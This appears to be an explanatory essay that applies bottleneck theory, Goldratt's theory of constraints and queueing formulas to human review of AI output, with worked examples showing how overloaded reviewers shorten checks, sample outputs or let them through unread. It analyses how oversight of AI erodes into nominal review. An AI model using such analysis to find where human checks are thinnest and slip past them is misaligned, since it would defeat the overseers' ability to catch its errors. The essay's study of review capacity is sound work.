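# Human review of AI output as a bottleneck: the pressure to add reviewers, relax checks or automate them

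## What does it mean to call human review of AI output a bottleneck?

Human review of AI output means that a person examines what an AI system has produced before it takes effect, or soon after. For example, a doctor reads a prescription that a system has drafted, or an engineer reads code that an AI agent has written. The law can require similar human oversight for high-risk systems, as Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act does (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, *Keeping an Eye on AI*, 2026). In production management, a bottleneck is the step whose limited capacity sets the output of the whole process. Calling review a bottleneck therefore means that the organisation would deliver more if its people could check more, and that a faster AI system would not help.

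The claim that human review is a bottleneck has become common. The AI company Anthropic wrote in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) that its code output per engineer had grown 200% in a year and that code review had become a bottleneck. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) extend the idea to the entire economy. They argue that once machines carry out most tasks cheaply, growth depends on "human verification bandwidth", the scarce capacity to check results and take responsibility for them. Anthropic was describing its own workflow while launching a product to relieve the bottleneck, and Catalini and colleagues were reasoning from a theoretical model. Production management defines "bottleneck" strictly enough for such claims to be tested.

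### Throughput, capacity and the slowest step

Throughput is the amount of work a process finishes per unit of time. Capacity is the most a single step can handle in that time. *Understanding the Supply Process*, a set of course slides from Seoul National University, describes a hot-dog factory with six steps. Per minute, the grinders can handle 8,800 hot dogs, the stuffing machines 6,900, the mixers 6,600, the inspectors 6,120, the peelers 5,600 and the ovens 5,000. The factory delivers 5,000 a minute because every hot dog has to go through an oven. Adding an inspector would not increase output. Adding a sixth oven would raise cooking capacity to 6,000 a minute, but output would rise only to 5,600, the peelers' limit.

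The same rule holds for computer systems. According to *Automating Computer Bottleneck Detection with Belief Nets* (2013), speeding up any resource other than the slowest one can never increase throughput and only lowers the utilisation of the resource that got faster. So if reviewers are the slowest step, a faster AI model lengthens the queue of work waiting for review without changing the amount of work that gets finished.

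Utilisation is the amount of work arriving at a step as a share of the step's available capacity. It can exceed 100%, and the queue grows for as long as it does. Some textbooks call this "implied utilisation" and use "utilisation" only for the share of capacity actually used, which cannot exceed 100%. In another of the Seoul examples, three clerks contact the former employers of job applicants, spending 15 minutes on each application. Fourteen applications arrive each hour, which means 210 minutes of work for 180 minutes of clerk time, or 117% utilisation. Another step in the same office, contacting applicants' professors, can handle only six applications an hour, half as many as the employer check, but it causes no trouble because only three an hour need it. Whether a step's capacity is too low depends on how much work arrives, and an organisation can largely choose how much work it sends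 to human review.

### The forms of human review

Writers on AI oversight usually place the human "in", "on" or "over" the loop. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defines a human in the loop as one who approves each decision, a human on the loop as one who monitors and intervenes on exceptions, and a human over the loop as one who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, think this spatial metaphor obscures more than it reveals. They ask instead whether an output would take effect if the human did nothing. The human is a gate if it would not, and a switch if the process would run anyway but the human can redirect it. This distinction is more useful for understanding bottlenecks, because work waits at a gate whenever the reviewer is busy.

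The simplest gate is a rule that a person must approve every item. Utah has let Doctronic, a health technology company, use AI to renew prescriptions in a pilot. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* requires a licensed practitioner to authorise every request in the pilot's first phase. About three months after launch, the pilot was still in that phase.

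When people review only flagged items, those outputs wait for a person's approval and the rest go out without it. A rule, a classifier or another AI system decides which outputs to flag, and even the best reviewer cannot catch a fault in an output they never see. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI assurance in public services, makes this point about its own routing procedure, although it did not test how well reviewers performed.

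With sampling after the fact, a reviewer reads some fraction of the outputs once they have taken effect. This delays nothing, but it comes too late to change the outputs reviewed. As Baum and Laux note, the correction reaches only the system's future behaviour. Sampling differs from holding outputs until someone has read them, however long that takes. If an office holds a week's decisions for review on Friday, those decisions are still waiting for a person.

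In monitoring with a power to stop, a supervisor watches the system as it runs and can interrupt it. The supervisor needs time to react, and sometimes there is none. Baum and Laux give the example of an autonomous vehicle's emergency braking, which happens too fast for anyone to correct in the moment.

A single deployment can move through several of these forms. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes a second Utah pilot, in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments and physicians review its prescriptions in three stages. The Doctronic pilot also has three phases, but accounts of its schedule differ. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 retrospectively. According to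 *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a note from the law firm Dinsmore, they review the first 250 renewals in each drug class, then a random sample of about 10%. The pilot covers 192 drugs, so the two schedules could require very different amounts of physician time.

AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, make human review harder. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls approval of each action "impossible by construction" for agents. Yet developers design agents to ask for permission as they work, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) observes that this blurs the line between user and overseer. Presumably both are right, and people approve only some of the actions. The reviewer is then often the person who asked for the work, who also has other things to do.

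A gate guarantees only that somebody acted. Baum and Laux count a mandatory sign-off as a gate no matter how routine it has become. *LAAF* (2026), an accountability framework for applications built on language models, reports repeated warnings that approving each output becomes a formality when reviewers have too much to read. Nominal review is review that still exists on paper but gets too little time or information to catch errors.

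### The capacity condition

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, puts the condition for substantive review into one line:

V × L ≤ C

V is the number of outputs that need review in a period. L is the reviewer time each output takes at the depth the institution requires. C is the reviewer time available in the period for work at that depth. Utilisation is V × L divided by C. Naito uses the inverse, C/(V × L), as a coverage ratio. When this ratio is below one, it is the share of the required review that the reviewers can supply.

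Suppose an AI system produces 120 outputs a day and a proper check takes 12 minutes. Checking them all takes 1,440 minutes a day, but three reviewers with six hours each for reviewing supply only 1,080, so utilisation is 133% and coverage is 75%. If the reviewers keep to 12 minutes, they finish 90 outputs a day and the other 30 join the queue. After a five-day week, the backlog is 150 outputs, or 30 hours of review. If they instead clear all 120 outputs each day, they can spend an average of 9 minutes on each.

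The six hours are easy to overlook. Three people on eight-hour days are present for exactly 1,440 minutes, so a manager who counted contracted hours would conclude that the team was just large enough. Georgia Tech's lecture *Flow Rate & Capacity Analysis* separates theoretical from effective capacity. A machine available 90% of the time, for example, provides 54 minutes an hour. Reviewers are probably available for a smaller share of their time, because they have meetings and other duties.

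Naito divides L into triage (deciding whether a passage is fact, inference or opinion, and so which standard applies), judgment of the content, and response, such as drafting a reasoned rejection. A more accurate model may shorten the judgment, but Naito expects it to shorten the other two only a little. Naito also presents the inequality as an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions, and the 12 minutes in the example reflect a decision about how deep a check should go. An organisation can therefore satisfy the condition on paper by declaring 9 minutes sufficient, which reduces the load to 120 × 9 = 1,080 minutes and balances the process.

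It could also let 30 outputs a day through unread. Assume, for illustration, that one output in twenty is faulty, which makes six a day, and that a 12-minute check catches 80% of faults. With enough reviewers to check every output, they find 4.8 faults a day and 1.2 go undetected. If 30 outputs picked at random skip the check, reviewers find 3.6 and 2.4 go undetected. The miss rate, the share of faulty outputs that go undetected, doubles from 20% to 40%. The number of recorded faults falls by a quarter, so quality seems to have improved to anyone who watches only that record. Naito makes the general point that institutions respond to the errors they observe, which are only the detected ones.

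The choice among the forms of review is in effect a choice of V. For the same 120 outputs:

| Form of review | Outputs a person reads per day | Reviewer minutes | Work that waits for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every item | 120 | 1,440 | All of it |
| Flagged items only, if a quarter are flagged | 30 | 360 | The flagged quarter |
| Sample of one in ten, after the fact | 12 | 144 | None |
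| Monitoring with a power to stop | No set number | Length of the watch | None, unless someone intervenes |

The second and third rows fit easily into 1,080 minutes. All of the saving comes from outputs that take effect before a person has read them.

### Testing whether review is the limit

An overloaded review step may not be the bottleneck. Kuo, Lim and Meerkov (1996), in *Bottlenecks in serial production lines*, define the bottleneck as the machine whose production rate most affects the line's performance. For review, a practical test is whether one more hour of reviewing raises finished output. The value of a reviewer-hour is the output it adds. In the example, this is five outputs for each of the first six extra hours, which raise the daily total from 90 to 120. After that, once any backlog has been cleared, another hour adds nothing because the AI system has produced nothing more to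 check.

Suppose that approved outputs then go to a release team that can handle 80 a day. The queue for review still grows by 30 a day, but an extra hour of review only adds five outputs to the pile awaiting release, and finished output stays at 80. A manager who hired another reviewer because of the queue would spend money without increasing that number. A short queue can also be misleading. Without the release limit, if the organisation capped submissions at 90 a day to match its reviewers, no queue would form, but review would still limit output.

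In *Throughput bottleneck detection in manufacturing*, Skoogh, Thürer and colleagues (2023) reviewed 14 ways of finding a bottleneck and judged the sensitivity test arguably the best. Its drawback is that it requires changing a step's capacity to see what happens, so it can't be done by observation alone. The other methods have different weaknesses. Queue measures can become inaccurate where space for waiting work is limited, utilisation measures are less reliable when several steps are near capacity, and long-run averages can miss a bottleneck that moves between steps.

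Kuo and colleagues knew this, and proposed an indirect method for factories that compares how often each machine is blocked, with nowhere to put its work, and how often it is starved of material. Only the second measure seems to apply to AI review. An AI system that writes to an unlimited digital queue never runs out of room, so blockage is of little use as a sign. The better sign is starvation downstream of review, where people or systems are ready to use approved output and do not have enough of it.

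Reviewers can also shorten their checks, and a nine-minute approval looks just like a twelve-minute one. If the three reviewers give each output 9 minutes, all 120 go out and no queue forms. An extra hour then adds half a minute to each check but no finished output, so by the test review is not a bottleneck. The test works only if the depth of the check stays fixed while the hours change, and one can't tell from production counts whether it has. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a report that a system at the payments company Stripe produces more than 1,300 code changes a week, and notes that one can't tell from the figure how deep the review was or whether human review changed any verdict.

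### Why reviewer time is scarce

Checking takes expertise, which people build up slowly. Catalini and colleagues argue that people gain this expertise largely through routine work, so automating entry-level tasks shrinks the future supply of reviewers. They add that the first widely adopted AI products produced output that a person could verify in seconds, such as chat, images and short pieces of code. Longer tasks with higher stakes can't be checked that quickly, except where a mechanical check can establish correctness, a case that Naito sets aside.

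Experts also aren't interchangeable. Gaube and colleagues want overseers to have domain knowledge, context-specific insight, the understanding to see when action is needed, and the control to take it. An excellent engineer on loan from another team may still need 20 minutes for a review that a colleague who knows the code does in 12, and so review three outputs an hour instead of five.

Naito notes that limits on working memory and sustained vigilance also cap C, and that fatigue or overload can push effective capacity below that cap. *Queue & AI* (2026) likewise treats careful checking as using up scarce attention in a congested system. C may therefore fall as V rises, and three reviewers facing 1,440 minutes of work may supply fewer than 1,080 minutes of real checking.

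## What does the bottleneck literature recommend, and what does it predict for a review step?

When outputs need more review time than the reviewers have, an organisation must send fewer of them to review, spend less time on each, or find more reviewer time. Factory managers have long faced the same choice with machines. The best-known advice comes from Eliyahu Goldratt, a physicist who wrote a scheduling program for a neighbour's chicken-coop plant in the late 1970s. The program tripled the plant's output, according to *The evolution of a management philosophy* (Watson, Blackstone and Gardiner, 2007). Goldratt and Jeff Cox put the ideas behind it into *The Goal* (1984), a bestselling novel about a failing factory, and Goldratt later developed them into the "theory of constraints".

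### Goldratt's five steps

In this theory a constraint is anything that keeps a system from doing better at its goal. It may be a machine or team with too little capacity, a shortage of customers, or a rule. As Watson and colleagues describe the method, managers first decide what the system is for and how to measure that. Then they take five steps:

1. Identify the constraint.
2. Exploit it, which means getting the most out of it with existing resources.
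3. Subordinate everything else to it, so that the other steps work at a pace it can absorb.
4. Elevate it by adding capacity.
5. If it is no longer the constraint, start again, and do not let inertia set in.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Goal*, a set of lecture slides, matches the steps to events in the novel, where the constraints are a machine called the NCX-10 and a heat-treatment oven. The factory stops leaving them idle over lunch (exploit). It puts red and green tags on parts so that workers elsewhere know which to process first (subordinate). Then it brings an old machine back into use and sends some heat treatment to an outside firm (elevate). The tags eventually cause new problems, an example of the inertia in step five.

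The order matters because getting more out of a constraint's existing capacity (exploiting it) usually costs less than adding capacity (elevating it). If reviewers lose two hours of an eight-hour day to meetings and other duties, a manager following Goldratt would try to recover some of that time before hiring anyone.

Subordination is harder, because it leaves people and machines idle on purpose. Watson and colleagues recount that many workers at plants using Goldratt's software ignored its schedules and made unneeded parts to look busy, because their employers rated them on individual efficiency. AI agents create a similar temptation. In the blog post *Stop Reviewing Lint (AI Agents & Theory of Constraints)*, the software developer tiberriver256 imagines someone running five agents that produce 50 code changes a day. That person still reviews five changes a day, and the other 45 go stale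 and begin to conflict with one another.

Goldratt's method for preventing this is drum-buffer-rope. The drum is the constraint, which sets the pace. The buffer is a stock of waiting work that keeps the constraint from running out. The rope is a signal that releases new material only as fast as the constraint uses it. In the novel's factory, parts take about two weeks to reach the bottleneck, so managers release only the material it will need two weeks later. If three reviewers together finish 90 outputs a day, the AI system would produce 90 a day instead of 120, with perhaps half a day's work kept waiting in case the system fails. The 90 is an inflow limit, a cap on how much work may be submitted for review.

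Goldratt (2006), in *Standing on the shoulders of Giants*, argues that a production system needs a practical way of telling people when not to produce, and traces the idea to Henry Ford and Taiichi Ohno of Toyota. Ford limited the space for unfinished parts between work centres, so workers had to stop when it filled up. Ohno used cards, and a work centre without a card could not produce.

### What an hour of review is worth

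Goldratt's best-known rule is that an hour lost at a bottleneck is an hour lost to the whole system, while an hour saved anywhere else is "just a mirage". MIT OpenCourseWare gives an example with three departments that can handle 100, 75 and 110 units a week. Spending $100,000 on the slowest would let it handle 25 more units a week and save $20,000 a year in labour. The department's manager, counting only the labour savings, would expect the investment to take five years to pay back. But each extra unit brings in $100 of profit, so the factory gains another $130,000 a year and recovers the investment in eight or nine months.

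The same reasoning gives a dollar value for reviewing time. Suppose each AI output is worth $40 to the organisation once it goes out, and a reviewer passes five an hour. While review is the bottleneck, an hour of reviewing is worth $200, whatever the reviewer's wage. Buteau's summary of *The Goal* instead divides the whole system's operating expense by the hours the bottleneck works, which gives an average cost per hour. A manager deciding whether to add an hour needs the $200 figure, because it is what the next hour would bring in.

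The rule fails if another step sets the limit, such as a release team that can handle only 80 outputs a day. If the reviewers lost an hour and passed only 85 outputs that day, the team could still release 80. Yet the reviewers would count as a bottleneck under the novel's definition, quoted in LitCharts' *The Goal*, which is any resource whose capacity is no greater than the demand on it.

If review is the limit and a manager cuts the check from 12 minutes to 9, finished output rises from 90 to 120 a day, a gain of $1,200. That gain doesn't account for missed errors. To include them, we assume as before that one output in twenty is faulty and that a 12-minute check catches 80% of faults. We also assume that a 9-minute check catches 60% and that a fourth reviewer would cost $480 a day.

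| Option | Outputs finished per day | Faults caught | Faults released | Daily gain, ignoring faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three reviewers, 12 minutes | 90 | 3.6 | 0.9 | – |
| Three reviewers, 9 minutes | 120 | 3.6 | 2.4 | $1,200 |
| Four reviewers, 12 minutes | 120 | 4.8 | 1.2 | $720 |

The shorter check releases 1.5 more faults a day, so the change loses money if a released fault costs more than $800 on average. Compared with hiring, it saves $480 and releases 1.2 more faults, so hiring is better if a fault costs more than $400. The manager would have trouble seeing this in the review records, because three reviewers catch 3.6 faults a day with either check.

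A high value per reviewer-hour is therefore at least as strong a reason to hire more reviewers as to speed up their checks. But shortening checks needs no budget and can start immediately.

### The standard remedies and their review equivalents

Textbook advice on bottlenecks mostly comes down to more staff, longer shifts, more or faster machines, less downtime, and fewer tasks that add no value. MIT OpenCourseWare's list also includes subcontracting and putting quality control in front of the bottleneck. Each has an equivalent in human review:

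| Factory remedy | Equivalent for review | Effect with 120 outputs a day |
|---|---|---|
| More staff | Hire or train reviewers | A fourth reviewer adds 30 finished outputs |
| Longer shifts | More reviewing hours per person | Two more hours each add 30, if attention holds |
| Less downtime | Fewer meetings and interruptions | One more hour each adds 15 |
| More or faster machines | An automated check that passes some outputs alone | Each output it passes frees 12 minutes |
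| No tasks without value | Reviewers stop fixing formatting or filling in duplicate forms | Three minutes saved per output add 30 |
| Subcontracting | Outside reviewers or less specialised staff take simple outputs | Frees expert time, if the sorting is right |
| Quality control before the bottleneck | Automated checks return obvious faults first | Fewer repeat reviews |

Some of these recommendations suit human reviewers poorly. A reviewer may read less carefully when tired, while an oven cooks as well in its tenth hour as in its first. MIT OpenCourseWare also suggests speeding up the bottleneck, which makes sense for a machine that makes the same part at either speed. In Yeret Agility's *AI Coding Made Code Review the Bottleneck. Now What?*, a consultant says that asking reviewers to work faster is the wrong response, and lists rubber-stamped approvals among the effects of the growing load.

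Removing wasted effort looks more promising. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes research on why people accept wrong AI outputs, which found that people were more engaged when checking was easier. Showing the evidence beside each output might therefore save minutes and improve the check. In the table, saving three minutes on formatting and forms adds as much output as cutting the check to nine minutes, without reducing the time reviewers spend looking for errors.

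The advice to inspect early also comes from the novel. According to SuperSummary's study guide *The Goal*, a member of the factory's team suggests moving quality control ahead of the bottlenecks. Buteau explains that scrapping a part before the bottleneck wastes only its material, while scrapping it afterwards also wastes bottleneck time.

This advice is hard to apply when the bottleneck is itself an inspection, because the team has to keep defective work out of the stage that detects defects. In *AI versus throughput*, Nygard (2026) recommends that software teams do more of the checking while the code is being written, for instance by having agents run builds and tests on their own computers. Otherwise each rejection creates what Nygard calls failure demand, because the agent fixes the defect and sends another change to be checked. In the running example, the 3.6 outputs rejected each day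 would take another 43 minutes of review if every one came back for a full check.

tiberriver256 estimates the saving from early inspection with ten imaginary code changes. Seven have trivial faults such as wrong indentation, two have real bugs, and one is clean. If all ten go straight to a person, that person does ten first reviews and nine repeats, or 19 in all. With a linter (a program that flags simple coding faults) and an automatic formatter in front, tiberriver256 counts only five. That total leaves out the seven changes with trivial faults, which still need a human reading once an agent has fixed them. Including them brings the total to 12, which is still 37% fewer than 19.

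### Objections from operations research

In *From the Flawed “Theory of Constraints” to Hierarchically Balancing Criticalities (HBC)*, Trietsch (2004) accepts that Goldratt's approach often leads to major successes but denies that it is a theory or a correct method. The published version, Trietsch (2005), calls the approach a useful way to focus attention. Several of the objections are relevant to review.

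Trietsch argues that the rule about lost hours holds only when capacities never vary and schedules never conflict, conditions that are never met in practice. With random arrivals, even a bottleneck sometimes runs out of work unless the queue in front of it can grow without limit. The $200 is therefore an upper bound, since an extra hour of review adds nothing when the queue is empty. This matters little at 133% utilisation, when work is nearly always waiting, but it matters more as the organisation brings review capacity closer to demand.

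Drum-buffer-rope also leaves the steps after the bottleneck uncontrolled. Goldratt compared production to a line of marching soldiers, with a rope from the front soldier to the slowest one. Trietsch points out that if a soldier behind the slowest one twists an ankle, that soldier falls behind, because the rope doesn't reach that far. Trietsch would tie the rope to the last soldier instead, which means capping all unfinished work in the system. If a review team accepted 90 outputs a day and the release team after it could handle only 80, ten more approved outputs would pile up each day unless all unfinished work was capped.

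Trietsch also finds the advice on capacity inconsistent. Goldratt tells managers not to balance the capacities of different steps, but repeatedly adding capacity to the slowest step, as he also advises, brings them closer together. And because Goldratt's measure of throughput leaves out operating costs, maximising it can justify wasteful spare capacity. Trietsch would weigh the cost of each resource against the value of the throughput it supports. For review, that means comparing the cost of a fourth reviewer with the value of what the reviewer adds, as in the $720 example above.

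To decide which work to do first, the theory ranks products by what they contribute per minute of bottleneck time. *Theory of constraints and the combinatorial complexity of the product-mix decision* (Linhares, 2009) showed that this ranking can fail even with a single bottleneck, because a factory must make whole units. Suppose a reviewer has 30 minutes left and three outputs to check. One is worth $70 and takes 20 minutes, and the other two are worth $45 each and take 15 minutes each. The ranking puts the $70 output first, at $3.50 a minute against $3.00, but the remaining ten minutes are too short to check either of the others. Checking those two instead would have released $90 of work. The ranking also pushes slow checks to the back of the queue, and an output may be slow to check because its errors are hard to find.

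Evidence on how well the theory works is mixed. Watson and colleagues cite a review of publicly disclosed results in which throughput or revenue rose by an average of 63% across 22 observations, excluding one outlier of 600%, but companies are more likely to publicise successes. Studies comparing the theory with just-in-time production, the Toyota approach, disagree about which produces more. Watson and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to loose definitions of what applying the theory involves.

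There may also be no single constraint. In the product development newsletter post *TBM 427 the bottleneck strike again*, cutlefish compares a struggling company to a cluttered house whose owner keeps adding storage. The house does lack space, but the owner's habits also keep filling it. A long review queue could likewise result from vague requests, oversized outputs and too few reviewers at once.

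### From advice to predictions

Managers do not necessarily take this advice. Goldratt (1996), in *My Saga to Improve Production*, recalls that most readers of *The Goal* called its message common sense and then failed to apply it, even in companies whose president had made the book required reading. Watson and colleagues cite a 2003 survey in which fewer than 5% of US manufacturing facilities used the theory to drive their improvement efforts. Of the 42 that did, only one said it had finished the change.

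Predicting what organisations will do about overloaded reviewers therefore takes a further assumption. A plausible one is that managers see delayed output more readily than missed errors, and choose whatever relieves the delay soonest at the lowest visible cost. Combined with the value of a reviewer-hour, it yields five predictions that Goldratt did not make:

1. Pressure on review grows with the gap between output and review capacity. At 120 outputs a day the gap is 30, worth $1,200. If a better AI system doubles production to 240, it is 150, worth $6,000. Each extra hour of review is still worth $200, but the process could now use 30 of them a day instead of six.

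2. Organisations add reviewers where they can train them quickly. A trainee who takes up an hour of an experienced reviewer's day costs the process $200 a day in lost output. Two weeks of training cost $2,000 on top of wages, and three months cost about $12,000. Naito expects training, tools and hiring to raise review capacity, but more slowly than AI-assisted output can grow.

3. Managers first cut the checks that seldom find anything. Three minutes of review cost $10 in lost output. A three-minute check that finds a fault in one output in 20 costs $200 per fault found. One that finds a fault in 2,000 costs $20,000. Cutting the second saves money unless the rare fault is very expensive, as it might be in medicine or at a bank.

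4. Money for automation goes to review. Making the AI system faster would only lengthen the queue, so a budget holder gets more from an automated check. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) applies similar reasoning to scientific publishing. It argues that human reviewers cannot keep up with the rising number of claims, so AI must take over audits such as running a paper's code. The argument takes that rising number as given, and so leaves out limiting submissions.

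5. The limit then moves downstream, to repair and incident response. If each released fault takes five hours to fix, cutting the check from 12 minutes to 9 raises repair work from 4.5 hours a day to 12. In software, Nygard expects the next bottleneck to be the systems that store, build, test and deploy code. He notes that GitHub, the code-hosting company, has blamed its poor availability on the acceleration of development with agents.

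Goldratt's own account suggests that companies might then cut reviewers. When factories improved production, the constraint moved elsewhere, and the improved departments appeared to have too many people. In the next downturn, companies cut staff there first, and performance collapsed. A review team that has caught up with its queue could look overstaffed in the same way, although it needs the spare time to absorb a busy week.

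Some of these predictions would also follow from ordinary cost-cutting, because a company that wants to spend less will drop checks that rarely find anything, whether or not work is waiting. But the bottleneck account also predicts that spending on reviewers or automation rises as the queue grows. It would be evidence against this account if organisations with long review queues were mostly shrinking their review teams and spending nothing on automated checks. Thorough review that survived a large and lasting gap would count against the first prediction, unless something such as a law or fear of liability kept it in place.

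### Where the factory analogy breaks down

An AI output that skips review usually looks the same as one that passed, whereas a customer will notice that a hot dog is raw if it skips the oven. Most outputs go through review unchanged, and the reviewers' product is the smaller number of errors they catch. Goldratt defines throughput as the rate at which the system makes money through sales, which includes the outputs that go out but not the errors that review stops.

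Reviewers, unlike an oven, can also change their own speed. Naito cites evidence from patent offices that when a promotion reduces the hours an examiner has for each application, the examiner searches less and grants more patents, and those patents are less often valid. Counting finished applications would make this look like higher capacity.

Goldratt's theory treats safety, quality and legal duties as necessary conditions, which an organisation must meet before it pursues its goal, so slowness alone doesn't justify dropping a check. If a law requires a doctor to approve each prescription, prescriptions issued without approval don't count as successful output. *Theory of constraints*, a review article, describes a constraint as a point around which managers can organise the business, so they don't have to remove it. A hospital could decide, for example, that its doctors' reading time should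 set the pace for everything else.

But the same theory also includes policy constraints, which Watson and colleagues define as formal or informal rules that limit a system's productive capacity. Goldratt spent years developing ways to find and replace mistaken policies. A rule that a person must approve every output fits the definition, so one manager could call it a policy constraint and another could call it a necessary condition. The theory has no test to tell which it is. To decide, a manager would need to know what the check catches and what harm a missed fault would do.

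Someone who wants to relax review can also argue that a check that never changes an outcome is waste by Goldratt's own standard and makes no one safer, even if it is called a safety measure. This is a good argument against nominal review, where people approve outputs they have had no time to read, but it is harder to apply to a check that looks for rare faults.

At 120 outputs a day, a check that finds a fault in one output in 2,000 would cover about 2,500 outputs in a month of 21 working days. If the faults occur at random, there is a 28% chance that the check finds nothing all month. A manager could easily conclude from that record that the check was useless. The record would look the same if the reviewers were too rushed to find the faults that were there, in which case the check would need more time.

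## Why would a careful reviewer check less as the queue grows?

Time spent checking one output delays every output waiting behind it. An extra ten minutes on a check delays no other output if the queue is empty, but if 20 outputs are waiting, it delays each of them by ten minutes, which adds up to more than three hours. A reviewer who weighs that delay against the chance of catching an error will check less as the queue grows, even if conscientious and fully alert. Queueing theory can be used to calculate how much less.

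### Waiting below full capacity

At 133% utilisation, as in the running example, the queue grows every day. But outputs also wait when utilisation is well below 100%, because they arrive irregularly and some take longer to check than others. A reviewer with nothing to do at ten o'clock can't use that time to check the five outputs that arrive together at eleven.

The Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, which dates from the early 1930s, gives the average wait before a single server starts on an item:

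W = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × S

Here ρ is utilisation, S is the average time needed to serve one item, and c² is the variance of that time divided by the square of its average. The average wait is a congestion factor times a variability factor times the average service time. The formula assumes that items arrive at random and that ρ is below one.

Take one reviewer whose checks last 12 minutes on average, with c² equal to one, so that the variability factor is also one:

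| Outputs arriving per hour | Utilisation | Congestion factor | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 50% | 1 | 12 minutes |
| 4 | 80% | 4 | 48 minutes |
| 4.5 | 90% | 9 | 1 hour 48 minutes |
| 4.75 | 95% | 19 | 3 hours 48 minutes |
| 4.95 | 99% | 99 | 19 hours 48 minutes |

When a reviewer's utilisation rises from 80% to 95%, they receive 19% more work, but the wait for review becomes almost five times as long because they can clear a backlog only in their spare time. If the reviewer goes to a one-hour meeting at 80% utilisation, 48 minutes of work piles up. With 12 spare minutes an hour, clearing it takes four hours. At 95% utilisation, 57 minutes of work piles up and the reviewer has only three spare minutes an hour, so clearing it takes 19 hours.

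Waits grow when check times vary, because a long check delays every output behind it. If every check took exactly 12 minutes, the waits in the table would halve. If half the checks took 2 minutes and half took 22, the average would still be 12, but 22 of every 24 minutes of checking would go to the long ones, so an output that arrived while the reviewer was busy would usually wait behind a long check. Bursts of arrivals also lengthen the wait, so outputs from AI agents that work overnight and submit everything at nine in the morning would presumably wait longer than the table suggests.

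Goldratt's advice to keep the bottleneck busy therefore has a drawback. The three reviewers, with 1,080 minutes a day between them, could take on 90 outputs if they used all their time, but only 72 if they left a fifth of it free.

### How faster work can lengthen the queue

*Queue & AI*, by Silvia Bartolucci and Pierpaolo Vivo, applies this formula to teams that use AI. The team is a single server, and each task goes through up to four stages:

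1. The AI system drafts the work, at almost no cost in human time.
2. A reviewer spends r hours checking the draft.
3. With probability p(r), the draft contains an error that the reviewer misses. Longer checks lower this probability, but each extra minute helps less than the one before.
4. A missed error comes back to the same team as rework, which takes μ hours on average.

The average human time per task is therefore r + p(r) × μ. In the paper's example, a task takes an hour by hand. With AI, the reviewer spends half an hour on each draft, and 15% of drafts come back. The average time with AI is 51 minutes, which implies that each piece of rework takes about 2 hours 20 minutes. Most tasks therefore take 30 minutes, but those that come back take nearly three hours in total.

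Suppose one task arrives every two hours. By the formula, the average wait is 33 minutes if people do everything by hand and 42 minutes if they use AI, even though the average task is nine minutes shorter with AI. Bartolucci and Vivo call this the "variance wedge". It disappears once about 0.76 tasks arrive per hour, because the manual team is then so busy that shortening the average task reduces the wait more than the occasional long task increases it. At 0.9 tasks an hour, AI cuts the wait from about five hours to about three.

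In this example, the AI route is never more than two minutes slower in total, counting both the wait and the task itself, whatever the arrival rate. At one task every two hours, both routes take about 93 minutes. The AI route would be far slower if errors were rarer but more severe. If 1.5% of drafts each led to 23 hours and 20 minutes of rework, the average task would still take 51 minutes, but the wait would be nearly four hours. A manager who tracked only average task time would see no difference between these two cases.

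For a team that is already overloaded, what matters most is whether AI reduces the average load. It does so only if review time plus expected rework is less than the time the task takes by hand:

r + p(r) × μ < manual time

The example passes, at 51 minutes against 60, but it would fail if reviewers missed errors in more than about 21% of drafts. The team must also send enough of its work through AI to stop the queue growing. If 1.1 one-hour tasks arrive per hour, a team working without AI is at 110% utilisation, and at least 61% of tasks have to go through AI. If 1.2 arrive, utilisation is 102% even when every task goes through AI.

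The calculation depends on counting all the rework. If missed errors go to customers, auditors or another department, the team's own records show 30 minutes a task instead of 51. Bartolucci and Vivo warn that an organisation can then appear to have gained capacity when it has only moved work elsewhere.

### The review threshold

So far the reviewer has spent the same time on every draft. In practice, an experienced reviewer can often tell from a quick look which drafts are risky, perhaps because the request is unusual or a calculation is missing. The model therefore lets the reviewer choose how long to check each draft, using four quantities:

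- π is the reviewer's estimate of the probability that the draft contains an error.
- K is the loss if the error gets through.
- κ is the effectiveness of review. At κ = 2, half an hour of checking removes 63% of the risk and an hour removes 86%.
- θ is the congestion cost of an hour of reviewer time, meaning the cost of the delay that the hour causes to everything else in the queue.

The reviewer chooses r to minimise the cost of delay plus the expected loss from a missed error:

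θr + Kπe^(−κr)

At the start of a check, reviewing reduces the expected loss at a rate of κKπ per hour and costs θ per hour. If κKπ is less than θ, the check is not worth starting. The two are equal at the review threshold:

π* = θ/(κK)

Drafts with a risk below π* go out unchecked. For riskier drafts, the reviewer continues until the remaining risk has fallen to π*, which takes ln(π/π*)/κ hours. With κ = 2 and K = 10, the threshold is 5% when θ is 1 and 20% when θ is 4. The effect on three drafts is as follows:

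| Risk before review | Check at θ = 1 | Risk left | Check at θ = 4 | Risk left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | None | 3% | None | 3% |
| 10% | 21 minutes | 5% | None | 10% |
| 40% | 62 minutes | 5% | 21 minutes | 20% |

Congestion thus leads the reviewer to skip the 10% draft and spend a third as long on the 40% draft. The 40% draft then goes out with a one-in-five chance of containing an error, though it would be recorded as checked.

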